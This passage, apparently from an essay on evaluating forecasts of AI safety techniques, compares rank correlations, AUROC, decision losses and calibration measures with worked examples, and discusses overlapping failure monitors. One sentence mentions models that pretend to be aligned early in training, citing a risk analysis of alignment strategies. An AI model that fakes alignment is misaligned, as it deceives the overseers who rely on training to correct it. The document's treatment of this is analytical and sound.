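Rank measures also affect what forecasters report. Suppose technique X is certain to cut failures by 5 points, while technique Y has a 40% chance of cutting them by 20 points and otherwise does nothing. X cuts failures more than Y 60% of the time, so a forecaster scored on pairwise accuracy should rank X first. But Y's expected reduction is 0.4 × 20 = 8 points, so a funder who chooses X because of that ranking gives up 3 points on average.

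The forecaster hasn't made a mistake, since X is more likely to win. Asking for effect sizes wouldn't solve the problem if the funder scored only their order. A forecaster who honestly reported the expected effects, 5 and 8, would get the order right only 40% of the time.

With more techniques, the best order for Kendall's tau has the largest sum of pairwise win probabilities, because each pair adds its chance of being right minus its chance of being wrong to the expected tau. For Spearman's rho, the best order sorts techniques by expected rank, the probability-weighted average of the ranks each could end up with. *Loss Function Based Ranking in Two-Stage, Hierarchical Models* (Lin, Louis and colleagues, 2006) derives this by applying to ranks the result that the mean minimises expected squared error.

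These two orders can differ. For example, if a third technique, Z, is certain to cut failures by 10 points, there is a 60% chance that the true order is Z, X, Y and a 40% chance that it is Y, Z, X.

| Forecast order | Expected tau | Expected rho |
|---|---|---|
| Z, X, Y | 0.47 | 0.4 |
| Z, Y, X | 0.33 | 0.5 |

Tau still favours X over Y. Rho now favours Y, because X is always one place below Z while Y is sometimes first. Y also has the larger expected effect. With only X and Y on the list, rho would have favoured X. Which of two techniques rho favours can therefore depend on which others are on the list, even though adding Z changed nothing about X or Y.

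Picking the likelier winner of each pair doesn't always produce a consistent ranking. Suppose one technique always gains 3 points, a second gains 5 with a 40% chance and otherwise 1, and a third gains 4 with a 60% chance and otherwise 0. If the results are independent, the first probably beats the second (60%), the second probably beats the third (64%) and the third probably beats the first (60%). A forecaster whose pairwise choices form a cycle therefore isn't necessarily careless.

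These problems disappear under some conditions. Lin and colleagues note that most rank-based criteria order techniques by expected effect if, for any two techniques, the forecaster thinks the same one is at least as likely to exceed any given level. X and Y don't meet this condition, because X is more likely to exceed 4 points but Y is more likely to exceed 10. Kline and colleagues show that the option more likely to win also has the larger expected value if beliefs about each option are independent bell curves of equal width. For a single pair, the widths can differ, because the difference between two independent bell curves is symmetrical around its mean. X and Y conflict because Y's possible effects are lopsided, since Y will probably have no effect but has a small chance of a large gain.

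### When a few techniques provide most of the value

Suppose a list contains ten safe techniques that each gain 5 points and ten long shots that each have a 10% chance of gaining 80. Each safe technique has a 90% chance of beating any given long shot, so the order with the highest expected tau puts all ten safe techniques first. A funder who backs those ten gets 5 points per project. Backing the ten long shots would yield an average of 8 points per project, but if their results are independent, there is a 35% chance that all ten would fail.

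Rank measures fall only slightly when a forecaster misses an exceptional technique. Suppose a forecaster ranks 20 techniques perfectly, except that the best one is placed last. Only 19 of the 190 pairs are wrong, so the pairwise accuracy is 90%, tau is 0.8 and rho is 0.71. If the best technique provides most of the total benefit, these scores are far too high.

Defenders of rank measures can reply that this matters much less when effects are evenly spread. If the results must be 20, 15, 10, 5 and 0 points in some order, neighbouring ranks always differ by 5 points, so ordering by expected rank gives the same list as ordering by expected effect. *Consistency of Ranking Estimators* (Kenney, 2019) gives a more general version. As the list grows, ordering by expected rank becomes equivalent to penalising each misordered pair by the share of options between them. If the effects are evenly spread,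 this share is proportional to the difference in effect.

This reply is right for Spearman's rho but only partly right for Kendall's tau. If the two orders in the example with three techniques keep their probabilities but the results are always 10, 5 and 0 points, tau still favours X over Y, although their expected effects are now 3 and 4 points. Choosing X now lowers the expected effect by 1 point rather than 3.

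Real effects may be less evenly spread. In the employment experiment that Kline and colleagues analyse, the most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the job contacts lost to discrimination. If companies' levels of discrimination had been evenly spaced from zero to the maximum, that fifth would have accounted for 36%. If many safety techniques do nothing and a few do a lot, their effects are probably more concentrated than that.

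Weighting each misordered pair by the difference in measured effect fixes this. Putting X above Y then carries a penalty of 15 points if Y works, so the expected penalty is 0.4 × 15 = 6. Putting Y above X carries a penalty of 5 points if Y fails, so the expected penalty is 0.6 × 5 = 3. The expected penalties differ by 3, which is also the difference between the expected effects. Kenney proves that the two differences are always equal, so the order of expected effects is the best order under this penalty and cycles are impossible. In the running example, the differences over all ten pairs add up to 96 points. Forecaster 2's misordered pairs account for 8 of those points and Forecaster 3's account for 42.

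Kline and colleagues also consider squaring the differences, but this would favour long shots too much. If Y had only a 20% chance of success, its expected effect would be 4 points, less than X's 5. But the expected squared penalty would be lower for putting Y first (20) than for putting X first (45).

### When dividing by the results rewards a false order

DCG can also reward the order of expected effects, if the gains are the effects themselves. Putting Y first then gives an expected DCG of 11.2, compared with 10.0 for putting X first. But nDCG, which divides DCG by the DCG of the perfect order, favors putting X first, by 0.90 to 0.78. The perfect order has a DCG of 5 if Y fails and about 23 if Y works, so the division shrinks the reward for putting Y first when Y works. *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric* (2023) proves that DCG and nDCG agree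 on any single list but can rank methods differently when averaged over several.

The AUROC has the same weakness, because it divides by the number of pairs with one success and one failure, which also depends on the results. Byrne imagines 100 yes-or-no outcomes, ten of which share some feature. There are two equally likely scenarios:

| | Chance of success with the feature | Chance of success without it |
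|---|---|---|
| Scenario A | 40% | 50% |
| Scenario B | 95% | 90% |
| Average | 67.5% | 70% |

An honest forecaster would rank the ten cases with the feature last, for an expected AUROC of 0.496, but ranking them first would give 0.504. In scenario A, roughly half the cases succeed, so there are about 2,500 pairs of a success and a failure. In scenario B, nearly all succeed, so there are only about 860. Each pair therefore affects AUROC almost three times as much in scenario B, where the feature helps. A similar problem could arise if a laboratory tested 100 safety techniques on one model without knowing whether that model would be easy or hard to improve.

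The gain here is tiny, but in Byrne's more contrived example with four outcomes, a false order scores 0.69 and the honest one 0.65. This manipulation doesn't work on the AUROC if the outcomes are independent or the number of successes is fixed in advance. A funder can fix that number by defining success as finishing among the ten best techniques. Counting the correctly ordered pairs without dividing by the number of success-failure pairs also prevents the manipulation, since ordering cases by their probability of success always maximises the expected count.

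All forecasts must also be submitted before the first result is known. Otherwise, as Byrne shows, a forecaster can get a perfect AUROC without knowing anything about which techniques will work, by giving each new technique a forecast above those of all past failures and below those of all past successes. If the technique succeeds, its forecast is above those of all earlier failures, and if it fails, its forecast is below those of all earlier successes.

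## What does a decision loss measure?

A decision loss is the value that someone gives up by acting on a forecast instead of on the true results. To calculate it, a funder applies a rule that picks an action based on the forecasts, then subtracts what that action achieved from what the best available action would have achieved. In the running example, a funder who follows Forecaster 2 and backs B instead of A has a loss of 20 − 12 = 8 points.

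If f stands for the forecasts, y for the measured effects, a(f) for the action that the rule picks and V(a, y) for the value of an action a, then

loss = maxₐ V(a, y) − V(a(f), y),

where the maximum covers every action the funder could have afforded.

The forecaster can't influence the best possible value, so they minimise expected loss by leading the funder to the action with the highest expected value. Decision loss therefore favours technique Y, which has a 40% chance of gaining 20 points, over technique X, which always gains 5, although pairwise accuracy favours X. But if the funder measures the result as a share of the best possible value, X ranks higher, because it achieves 70% of that value on average and Y only 40%.

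### Backing a fixed number of techniques

For a funder who backs k techniques, the loss is

Lₖ = (sum of the k largest measured effects) − (sum of the measured effects of the k techniques with the highest forecasts).

The last column of this table gives the average loss from choosing techniques at random.

| Techniques backed | Best possible total | Forecaster 1 | Forecaster 2 | Forecaster 3 | Random choice |
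|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 10.8 |
| 2 | 32 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 13.6 |
| 3 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 14.4 |
| 4 | 46 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 9.2 |
| Average | | 0 | 2 | 10.5 | 12 |

With money for two techniques, a funder who follows Forecaster 3 backs A and E. E did nothing, so the loss rises from 0 to 12. Forecaster 2's loss falls from 8 to 0, because swapping A and B doesn't matter when the funder backs both. The larger budget therefore reverses the ranking of Forecasters 2 and 3, even though their forecasts haven't changed. If the funder can back three or four techniques, following Forecaster 3 is worse than choosing at random.

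The loss is also coarse, because a funder who backs one of the five techniques can lose only 0, 8, 10, 16 or 20 points. Forecasters therefore often tie. Forecasters 1 and 2 tie in three of the four rows above, even though one of them doubled every effect. Someone who picks at random also has a one in five chance of losing nothing.

Most of the information in the forecasts doesn't affect the loss. If the funder backs two techniques, Forecaster 2 could have predicted that C, D and E would each make the model 100 points worse and still had a loss of 0. A funding round yields a single number, while squared error uses all five forecasts.

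Averaging over k helps with all of these weaknesses. The four losses add up to 8 for Forecaster 2 and 42 for Forecaster 3, the same totals as in the previous section, where each misordered pair was weighted by its difference in effect. These totals always match. Suppose a forecaster starts from the perfect order and swaps the techniques in places k and k + 1. This changes the funder's choice only when the budget is k, and the extra loss is the difference between the two effects. Any other order can be built from such swaps, each of which misorders one more pair, so the losses over all budgets add up to the weighted total for the misordered pairs.

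An even average treats every budget as equally likely. A funder who expects to back two or three techniques can average only those two rows, which gives 0 for Forecaster 2 and 15 for Forecaster 3.

### Adopting every technique that passes a threshold

Suppose a laboratory has no fixed number of places to fill and adopts every technique whose forecast effect exceeds a cost c, expressed in percentage points. It makes a mistake only if c lies between the forecast and the measured effect y, and it then loses |y − c| points.

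| Cost of each technique | Forecaster 1 | Forecaster 2 | Forecaster 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1 | 0 | 13 |
| 15 points | 8 | 5 | 0 |

Forecaster 1 had no loss at any budget but has a loss here at both costs. At a cost of 15 points, the doubled forecasts lead the laboratory to adopt B and C, which aren't worth adopting at that cost. Forecaster 2's numbers are nearly right, but the forecast of 13 for A falls on the wrong side of the threshold. Forecaster 3, who put four of the five techniques in reverse order, gets every decision right.

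Squared error is what comes from adding up these losses over all possible costs. If a forecast f is above the measured effect y, the laboratory wrongly adopts the technique at every cost between y and f, and loses c − y each time:

∫ from y to f of (c − y) dc = (f − y)²/2.

The total is the same if f is below y, which is why Forecaster 1's doubled effects had the same squared error as a row of zeros. A forecast of 40 for A is harmful if the cost is between 20 and 40 points, and a forecast of 0 is harmful if the cost is between 0 and 20. The total is 200 for each forecast. A laboratory that knows its techniques cost less than 20 points has no reason to treat the two forecasts as equally bad.

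For forecasts of the probability of success, the threshold depends on how bad the two possible mistakes are. Let C_FP be the loss from adopting a technique that fails (a false positive) and C_FN the loss from rejecting one that would have succeeded (a false negative). If the chance of success is p, adopting has an expected loss of (1 − p)C_FP and rejecting has an expected loss of pC_FN. Adopting is therefore better when

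p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Over a whole set of techniques, the loss is C_FP times the number of false positives plus C_FN times the number of false negatives.

The example of 100 techniques from the section on proper scoring rules shows how much the costs matter. One forecaster gave 20 techniques a 90% chance of success, and 12 of them succeeded. The same forecaster gave the other 80 a 30% chance, and 8 succeeded. The table compares those forecasts with a constant 20% for every technique and with corrected forecasts of 60% for the first group and 10% for the second.

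| Loss from adopting a failure | Loss from rejecting a success | Threshold | 90% or 30% | 20% every time | 60% or 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100,000 | £300,000 | 25% | £8.0m | £6.0m | £3.2m |
| £200,000 | £200,000 | 50% | £3.2m | £4.0m | £3.2m |
| £300,000 | £100,000 | 75% | £3.2m | £2.0m | £2.0m |

At a threshold of 25%, the forecasts of 30% lead the laboratory to adopt all 100 techniques, 80 of which fail. At 50%, the same forecasts do as well as the corrected ones, because the correction moves no forecast across the threshold. The loss also depends on the laboratory's rule. If the laboratory had noticed that techniques forecast at 30% succeed only 10% of the time, it could have cut its loss in the top row from £8 million to £3.2 million.

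Betting returns, which some forecasting leaderboards report, are a decision loss of this kind with the market price as the threshold. If a contract costs 40p and pays £1 when an event happens, it is worth buying only if the event has more than a 40% chance. Forecasters who say 41% and 90% will both buy it, while one who says 39% won't. If the event happens, both buyers earn 60p per contract, although their Brier scores are 0.35 and 0.01. A forecaster who agrees with the market price has no reason to bet and so earns nothing, however accurate the price is. Unsurprisingly, then, Brier scores and earnings ranked the models slightly differently on the leaderboard by Yang and colleagues.

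### Testing a metric against decisions

Someone who uses a metric to choose between forecasters wants it to rank them by how useful they are. Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) turn this goal into a definition in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*. They study machine learning models, but the definition works equally well for human forecasters.

It starts with a family of decisions, such as all thresholds or all values of k. Each decision θ has a utility U_θ(f, y), the value of acting on forecasts f when the results are y, and gets a weight π(θ) that can't be negative. A metric M, for which lower is better, is decision-aligned with the family if there are weights such that, for any results y,

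h_y(M(f, y)) = −∫ U_θ(f, y) π(θ) dθ for all forecasts f,

where h_y is some strictly increasing function. In other words, the metric must rank any two sets of forecasts exactly as the weighted sum of utilities would, including ties. The function h_y may change with the results, but the weights may not. Using losses instead of utilities would make no difference, since the best possible value is the same for every forecaster.

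The Brier and logarithmic scores pass this test for threshold decisions, with the weights given by Schervish's result. Schneider and colleagues call those weights pathological, because the logarithmic score puts unlimited weight on extreme thresholds and the Brier score weights all thresholds equally. That seems too harsh on the Brier score, since equal weights are reasonable for someone who has no idea how the forecasts will be used.

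Their separability lemma rules out many other metrics. In a threshold decision, the laboratory judges each technique separately, so the total utility is a sum with one term per technique. Any weighted average over thresholds is also such a sum. As with these sums, whether a change to one forecast improves an aligned metric's score therefore can't depend on the other forecasts.

Expected calibration error, the average gap between forecasts and actual success rates, doesn't have this property. Raising one forecast from 52% to 58% could cancel out an error elsewhere in the same bin or add to it, depending on the other forecasts there. Rank measures don't have the property either, because they compare each forecast with the others.

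The lemma doesn't apply to top-k selection, because whether a funder backs C also depends on the forecasts for A, B, D and E. Schneider and colleagues therefore examine seven metrics for yes-or-no outcomes directly: the logarithmic score, the Brier score, accuracy, two calibration errors and two measures of how well a model's uncertainty predicts its mistakes. None of the seven aligns with top-k selection.

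The proof uses a case where every option fails. All choices are then equally worthless, so an aligned metric would have to give every forecast the same score. But the Brier score is 1/16 for a forecaster who says 25% every time and 9/16 for one who says 75%. The other metrics also give different scores to forecasts that are equally useless in this case.

This argument shows only that the metrics break ties between forecasters, which does a funder no harm. The more serious problem is that a metric can give a better score to the forecaster who leads to the worse choice, as squared error did when it ranked Forecaster 2 above Forecaster 1.

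The result also leaves out the ordinary AUROC, which does align with top-k selection if no forecasts are tied. Suppose a funder counts the successes among the top k techniques for every k from 1 to n − 1 and adds up the counts. Each success adds one to the total for every technique ranked below it, so the total is the number of correctly ordered success-failure pairs plus the number of pairs of successes, which is the same for all forecasters. If A, B and C count as successes, Forecaster 2's counts are 1, 2, 3 and 3, which total 9, and Forecaster 3's are 1, 1, 1 and 2, which total 5. Subtracting the three pairs of successes and dividing by the six success-failure pairs gives the AUROCs from the previous section, 1.0 and 0.33. The utility in the definition is the share of successes among the top k, so adding up the counts corresponds to weights π(k) = k.

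### Choosing the weights deliberately

Schneider and colleagues propose that evaluators choose the weights themselves and use the weighted sum as the metric, which they call a prior-weighted utility metric. For threshold decisions, they choose weights that peak at a threshold of 10%, with nine tenths of the weight between about 3% and 36%. This suits decisions in which missing a success is much worse than adopting a failure. For top-k selection, the weights peak at choosing 1% of the options. UK AISI funded about 7% of the applications in its first round, so a similar funder would need to move the peak.

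These metrics are proper, so the risk of manipulation comes from the evaluator, not the forecasters. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that someone could choose weights to favour a particular model, and they recommend publishing the weights, trying alternatives and also reporting conventional metrics.

To test the metrics, they trained ten models to predict yes-or-no outcomes and ten to predict quantities, using five datasets for each group. They ranked the models by each metric and by the value of the decisions based on their forecasts, then compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau. They repeated this 100 times with different splits of the data.

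For threshold decisions, the new metric had the highest median tau on all five datasets, from 0.58 to 0.80, compared with 0.45 to 0.72 for the Brier score. The comparison favours the new metric because the decisions came from the same weights that define it. When Schneider and colleagues moved the peak of the decision thresholds to 90% without changing the metric, its agreement fell but remained among the highest.

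The results for top-k selection with yes-or-no outcomes are much less consistent. The new metric had the highest median on three of the five datasets, but its medians ranged from −0.11 to 1.00, and on three datasets the middle 90% of its results included zero. Schneider and colleagues suggest that choosing 1% of the options may be too easy, since every model might pick only successes. Top-k losses are coarse in this way, so even a metric designed for the decision can't rank models that all make perfect choices. For top-k selection among forecasts of quantities, where such ties are less likely, the new metric had medians of 0.81 to 0.96.

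Schneider and colleagues also tried three applied problems with real payoffs. In one, the operator of a Belgian wind farm must decide by noon how much electricity to offer for each hour of the next day. Offering too much or too little can lead to a penalty, so the operator may do better to make no offer when the forecast is very uncertain. They trained models on data from June to November 2024, calculated the earnings from following each one in December, and resampled the days of December 100 times to see how stable the results were.

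| Metric | Median tau with earnings | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| First new metric | 0.16 | −0.16 to 0.38 |
| Second new metric | 0.16 | −0.11 to 0.42 |
| Mean squared error | 0.09 | −0.47 to 0.64 |
| Logarithmic score | −0.16 | −0.47 to 0.25 |
| Expected calibration error | −0.24 | −0.51 to 0.12 |

The new metrics have the highest medians, but the paper overstates their agreement with earnings by calling it stable and positive. All the ranges include zero, and a tau of 0.16 means a metric orders only 58% of pairs correctly. The experiment covers a single month of prices, so it can't show that any of these metrics picks the more profitable model.

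The other two problems give somewhat better support. The new threshold metric agreed best with the profits from approving or declining credit. In the third problem, a lender spends a fixed budget on borrowers in order of their forecast chance of repaying, highest first, which is close to what a research funder does. The new top-k metric came second in that problem.

### When nobody knows what the decision will be

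A public forecast may have many users with different stakes, and beating a simple baseline on the Brier score doesn't guarantee that all of them benefit. In *U-Calibration*, Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) give an example in which half of all events happen. A forecaster says 0% or 100% each time and is right 80% of the time. The average Brier score is 0.20, better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. One user must bet on or against every event. A bet on the event wins 0.9 if it happens and loses 0.1 if it doesn't. A bet against it wins 0.1 if it doesn't happen and loses 0.9 if it does. A user who assumes a 50% chance every time always bets on the event and gains 0.4 per event on average. A user who follows the forecaster gains only 0.3, because some of the forecaster's mistakes lead to bets against events that happen, which lose 0.9 each. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a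 similar example exists for every bounded proper scoring rule, so switching to another such rule wouldn't solve the problem.

Their alternative, U-calibration error, measures how much the worst-off user could lose by following the forecaster instead of always forecasting the overall success rate. It is the largest difference in value between the constant forecast and the forecaster's predictions, across all possible decisions with payoffs in a fixed range. If the error is small, nobody facing such a decision loses much by trusting the forecaster instead of knowing only the overall success rate. Kleinberg and colleagues call these differences regret, which can be negative here because the baseline is a constant forecast, not the best possible choice.

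Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, use a more demanding baseline. They replace each forecast with the actual success rate of the cases that received it, and calculate how much a user would have gained from the correction. Calibration decision loss is the largest such gain across all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. If it is small, no user would have gained much by correcting the forecasts, so everyone can act on them as stated.

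In the table of 100 techniques, the forecaster who said 90% or 30% does badly by both standards. At a threshold of 25%, forecasting 20% for every technique would have saved the laboratory £2 million, and correcting the forecasts would have saved £4.8 million. The forecaster does worst at a threshold just under 30%, where the laboratory still adopts the 80 techniques that succeed only a tenth of the time.

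Calibration decision loss is never smaller than U-calibration error when both use the same range of payoffs, and Hu and Wu give an example where it is larger. In a version of their example with techniques, half of which succeed, a forecaster says 75% for every technique that will succeed and 25% for every one that will fail. No user would do better with a constant forecast of 50%, so the U-calibration error is zero. But a laboratory with a threshold of 20% adopts every technique, as it would with the constant forecast. It could have avoided all the bad ones if it had known that 25% meant certain failure, so the calibration decision loss is large.

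Hu and Wu also show that expected calibration error can greatly exaggerate the harm to users. In another example, 10,000 forecasts are spread evenly over 100 levels, and each is one percentage point too high. The expected calibration error is 0.01, but the calibration decision loss is at most 0.0008. A one-point error changes a user's decision only if the user's threshold lies between the forecast and its corrected value, so only about one in a hundred forecasts affects any given user.

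A guarantee for every user is valuable to someone publishing forecasts, but a funder can't use it to choose between two forecasters. Forecasting 20% for all 100 techniques has zero error by both measures. The corrected forecasts of 60% and 10% also have zero error, but they lose £2.8 million less at a threshold of 25%. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, note the same weakness in calibration itself. Judging by the worst case can even favour the less useful forecaster. The forecaster who said 90% or 30% has a larger error by both measures than the constant forecast, yet saves the laboratory £0.8 million by comparison when the two mistakes cost the same.

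A forecaster can achieve a low error without knowing the subject. Kleinberg and colleagues, and Hu and Wu, describe procedures that use only past forecasts and results, and partly randomise the next forecast. Over a long enough series, the average error by the relevant measure approaches zero, even if an opponent chooses the outcomes. Schneider and colleagues add that when a guarantee holds only up to some margin, the difference between two good forecasters may be smaller than that margin.

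Forecasters who know that a funder will score them on U-calibration may also have a reason to misreport. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (Qiao and Zhao, 2025) shows that forecasters can lower their expected error by exaggerating their uncertainty. It also proves that some forecasters can gain by being dishonest under any measure that limits the losses of all users and gives a low error to someone who correctly says 50% for a series of fair coins. This problem largely disappears if the true probabilities vary slightly at random. For that case, Qiao and Zhao propose a measure that adds up the gaps between outcomes and forecasts below a cut-off, takes the worst cut-off, and averages the result over random subsets of the events.

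A funder who wants to compare forecasters without choosing a threshold can draw a Murphy diagram, which plots each forecaster's loss at every threshold. Schneider and colleagues mention it as an alternative to their weighted sums. For the 100 techniques, the corrected forecasts have no higher loss than the constant 20% forecast at any threshold, so they are at least as good for everyone who uses a threshold rule. The forecaster who said 90% or 30% has a higher loss than the constant forecaster at thresholds between 20% and 30% and between 60% and 90%, but a lower loss between 30% and 60%. The funder can rank those two forecasters only by deciding which thresholds matter.

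## When is the right order enough, and when must the numbers be right?

The right order is enough if every technique costs the same, the funder backs a fixed number of them, their effects add up, and the funder chooses once, before seeing any results. The forecasts then affect the outcome only by determining which techniques the funder backs, which is why Forecasters 1 and 2 tied when the funder backed two. The funder doesn't even need a full ranking, only the right top group. *Causal Post-Processing of Predictive Models* (Fernández-Loría, Hou and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about choosing which people should receive a treatment when the number of places is fixed. When effects are uncertain, the right order is the order of expected effects, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values.

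Very inaccurate predictions can therefore be good enough when only their order matters. *Machine learning-assisted calibration of Agent-based Models* (2026) gives an example from a different field. It tunes the settings of a slow simulation, using a fast statistical model to predict which settings are worth running. The search uses these predictions only to rank the candidates. One such model had an R² of −2.94, so its squared error was almost four times that of always predicting the average. Replacing it with a neural network raised R² to 0.26, but the error of the tuned simulation fell only from 0.254 to 0.229. Forecaster 1 similarly has an R² of −1.8 but a perfect order.

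Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GPU Forecasters* by having AI models predict how much faster 480 programs for graphics chips would run than a reference program. They then calculated what share of the best available speed-up someone would find by running only the programs with the highest forecasts, and averaged that share over cutoffs from the top 1% to the top 50% of programs.

| Forecaster | Share of best speed-up found | Expected calibration error | Average error of forecast speed-up |
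|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3 Flash | 93% | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 83% | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 80% | 0.40 | 0.81 |

The most useful model was the worst calibrated, and the least useful was the best calibrated. Calibration error measures whether a model was right about its chosen range of speed-ups as often as its confidence implied. Models that forecast speed-ups more accurately were also more useful, so the calibration result doesn't show that the numbers were irrelevant. Both patterns reversed when Khan and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B with a reward based partly on the Brier score. Its calibration improved and its speed-up forecasts became less accurate, yet it found 2 percentage points more of the best speed-up. That gain is smaller than the standard deviation between repeated runs of the untrained model, which was almost 4 points.

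Ranking cases by something other than the estimated treatment effect sometimes gives a more accurate order of the effects themselves. *When Do Experiments Improve Treatment Prioritization?* (2022) compares two people who have a 20% and a 10% chance of some outcome without treatment. The treatment's effects on them differ by only 3.7 percentage points, and noise in the estimates reverses their order 19% of the time. Their untreated chances differ by 10 percentage points, so the same noise is less likely to reverse that order. A laboratory deciding which kinds of misbehaviour to train against might likewise do better to rank them by current failure rate, which is easier to measure than the improvement from training. This works only if higher failure rates go with larger improvements.

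*Metalearners for Ranking Treatment Effects* (2024) concludes that statistical models for such decisions should learn the ranking directly, because training them to estimate effects doesn't account for how good the resulting choices are. This is good advice as long as the four conditions hold.

### When the laboratory can adopt nothing

Suppose adopting a technique costs the equivalent of 15 points, and the laboratory can adopt any number of techniques, including none. The previous section gave the losses for this case, and the table adds the laboratory's overall gain.

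| Forecaster followed | Techniques adopted | Total effect | Total cost | Net gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 42 | 45 | −3 | 8 |
| 2 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | A | 20 | 15 | 5 | 0 |

**The forecaster with the perfect order does worst.** Following Forecaster 1 is worse than adopting nothing, because a ranking doesn't show where to stop.

The laboratory needs only one cut-off in the forecaster's own units, though, not corrections to all five numbers. For Forecaster 1, any cut-off from 24 up to just below 40 would select only A. Fernández-Loría and colleagues note that adjusting the cut-off often makes scores usable even when they estimate the effect poorly.

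A laboratory that can test techniques before adopting them could find the cut-off quickly. It would test the technique in the middle of the ranking, keep the half of the list that could still contain the cut-off, and repeat. If the order is right and the tests are accurate, this takes at most three tests for five techniques and eight for 150. If the order is wrong, the laboratory can reject techniques worth adopting. For example, if the cost is 5 points and the laboratory uses Forecaster 3's ranking (A, E, D, C, B), it tests D first and finds an effect of 4 points, so it rejects D, C and B and loses 12 points.

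### Unequal costs

Technique P gains 10 points and costs £1 million, while technique Q gains 24 points and costs £3 million. P gains 10 points per £1 million and Q gains 8. If there are plenty of projects like P, a funder with £3 million can get 30 points from three of them or 24 from Q.

| Forecasts | P, points per £1m | Q, points per £1m | Better value according to the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
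| Correct | 10 | 8 | P |
| Doubled | 20 | 16 | P |
| 6 points too low | 4 | 6 | Q |

Q has the larger forecast effect in every row, so rank correlation would give all three forecasters the same score. But only the forecaster who was 6 points too low leads the funder to choose Q, which loses 6 points. Doubling both forecasts doesn't change the choice, because it multiplies both ratios of effect to cost by the same factor. Subtracting the same amount from both forecasts lowers P's ratio more, because P costs a third as much as Q. The choice reverses whenever both forecasts are too low by the same amount and that amount is more than 3 points.

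If the funder can back only one technique and subtracts its cost from its effect, lowering every forecast by the same amount becomes harmless, while doubling every forecast can become harmful. Suppose one technique gains 10 points at a cost equivalent to 2 points, and another gains 14 at a cost equivalent to 8. The first is better, with a net gain of 8 points against 6. Lowering both forecasts by 6 points leaves it ahead by 2 to 0, but doubling them puts the second ahead by 20 to 18. Whether a forecaster's errors are harmless therefore depends on how costs enter the funder's decision.

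Ranking the projects by points per pound instead would make the right order enough again if the projects are small compared with the budget. With large projects, it can fail. Suppose there is only one P and the budget is still £3 million. Backing P leaves £2 million that the funder can't spend on Q, so Q is the better choice by 24 points to 10.

### Overlapping effects

Suppose a laboratory can afford two of three monitors, systems that check a model's outputs for failures. Monitor A catches 60% of failures. Monitor B catches 55%, nearly all of which A also catches. Monitor C catches only the 40% that A misses.

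| Pair | Sum of separate rates | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 115% | 62% |
| A and C | 100% | 100% |
| B and C | 95% | 93% |

The two monitors that do best individually make the worst pair. More accurate numbers for each monitor wouldn't help, because 60%, 55% and 40% are already correct. The laboratory needs to know which failures the monitors share.

No single ranking of the monitors is right both for choosing a pair and for choosing one monitor when A is unavailable. Ranking them A, C, B gives the right pair. But if A became unavailable and the laboratory could afford only one monitor, that ranking would lead it to choose C, although B catches more.

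*Team Performance with Test Scores* (Kleinberg and Raghu, 2015) proves that this problem can be severe. Its theorem is about choosing people for a team, but it also applies to techniques. Suppose techniques come in families. Each family addresses its own 11 causes of failure, and each member fixes a different ten of them. Individually, all the techniques look equally good, but ten from one family fix 11 causes in total, while ten from different families fix 100. However a forecaster scores each technique separately, there is some list of candidates that includes ten techniques from different families but whose ten highest scores all belong to one family.

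Overlap doesn't always change which pair of monitors is best. If monitors A, B and C caught failures independently of one another, A and B would together catch 82% and A and C 76%. Each pair's combined effect would still be less than the sum of its individual effects, but the best pair would again be the two best individual monitors.

AI safety techniques are unlikely to fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare seven techniques by which of seven conditions could make them fail. They argue that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails under different conditions from the others to one that fails under fewer conditions. Suppose ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failing, and a disaster requires all ten to fail. The chance of disaster is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if they always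 coincide.

Dung and Mai's comparison contains a case much like the three monitors. Representation engineering, which alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty, avoids five of the seven conditions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings, avoids two. Debate, which trains AI systems to argue against each other before a human judge, clearly avoids only one. But representation engineering already avoids both of the conditions that human feedback avoids, so combining the two avoids no more conditions than representation engineering alone. Debate adds protection against models that pretend to be aligned from early in training. These judgements come from reading the literature, and Dung and Mai call them exploratory. They show how a funder could check for overlap, but not which pair of techniques works best.

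A practical solution is to ask for forecasts in stages. Forecasters first predict each technique's effect alone. After the funder chooses the best one, forecasters predict how much each of the others would add to it. With monitor A already chosen, B would add 2 percentage points and C would add 40. Choosing two techniques from 150 this way takes 299 forecasts, compared with 11,175 for every possible pair. Kleinberg and Raghu cite a guarantee that this procedure achieves at least 63% of the best possible total, provided that choosing more techniques never increases how much another would add. Techniques that work only in combination violate this condition.

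Effects also don't add up when only the best result counts. Suppose a laboratory will test ten techniques and deploy one. It can test ten safe techniques that each gain 10 points for certain, or ten long shots that each have an independent 10% chance of gaining 80. Each safe technique has a larger expected effect than each long shot, 10 points against 8. But the best of the ten long shots gains 52 points on average, because there is a 65% chance that at least one will work. Kleinberg and Raghu propose scoring each candidate by its potential, the expected best result if it could make several independent attempts. With ten attempts, each safe technique scores 10 and each long shot scores 52. A ranking by this score is again enough, but forecasters must consider the whole range of possible effects to produce it. The score comes with only a weak guarantee, since the set it selects could in theory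 be about 30 times worse than the best one. If the laboratory chooses by expected effect instead, the possible shortfall has no fixed limit and grows with the number of techniques tested.

### Testing before choosing

In this example, the numbers for techniques X and Y differ from those in the earlier sections. X is certain to gain 6 points, while Y has a 25% chance of gaining 20 and otherwise does nothing. The laboratory can adopt only one. Y's expected gain is 5 points, so a laboratory that can't run any tests should adopt X.

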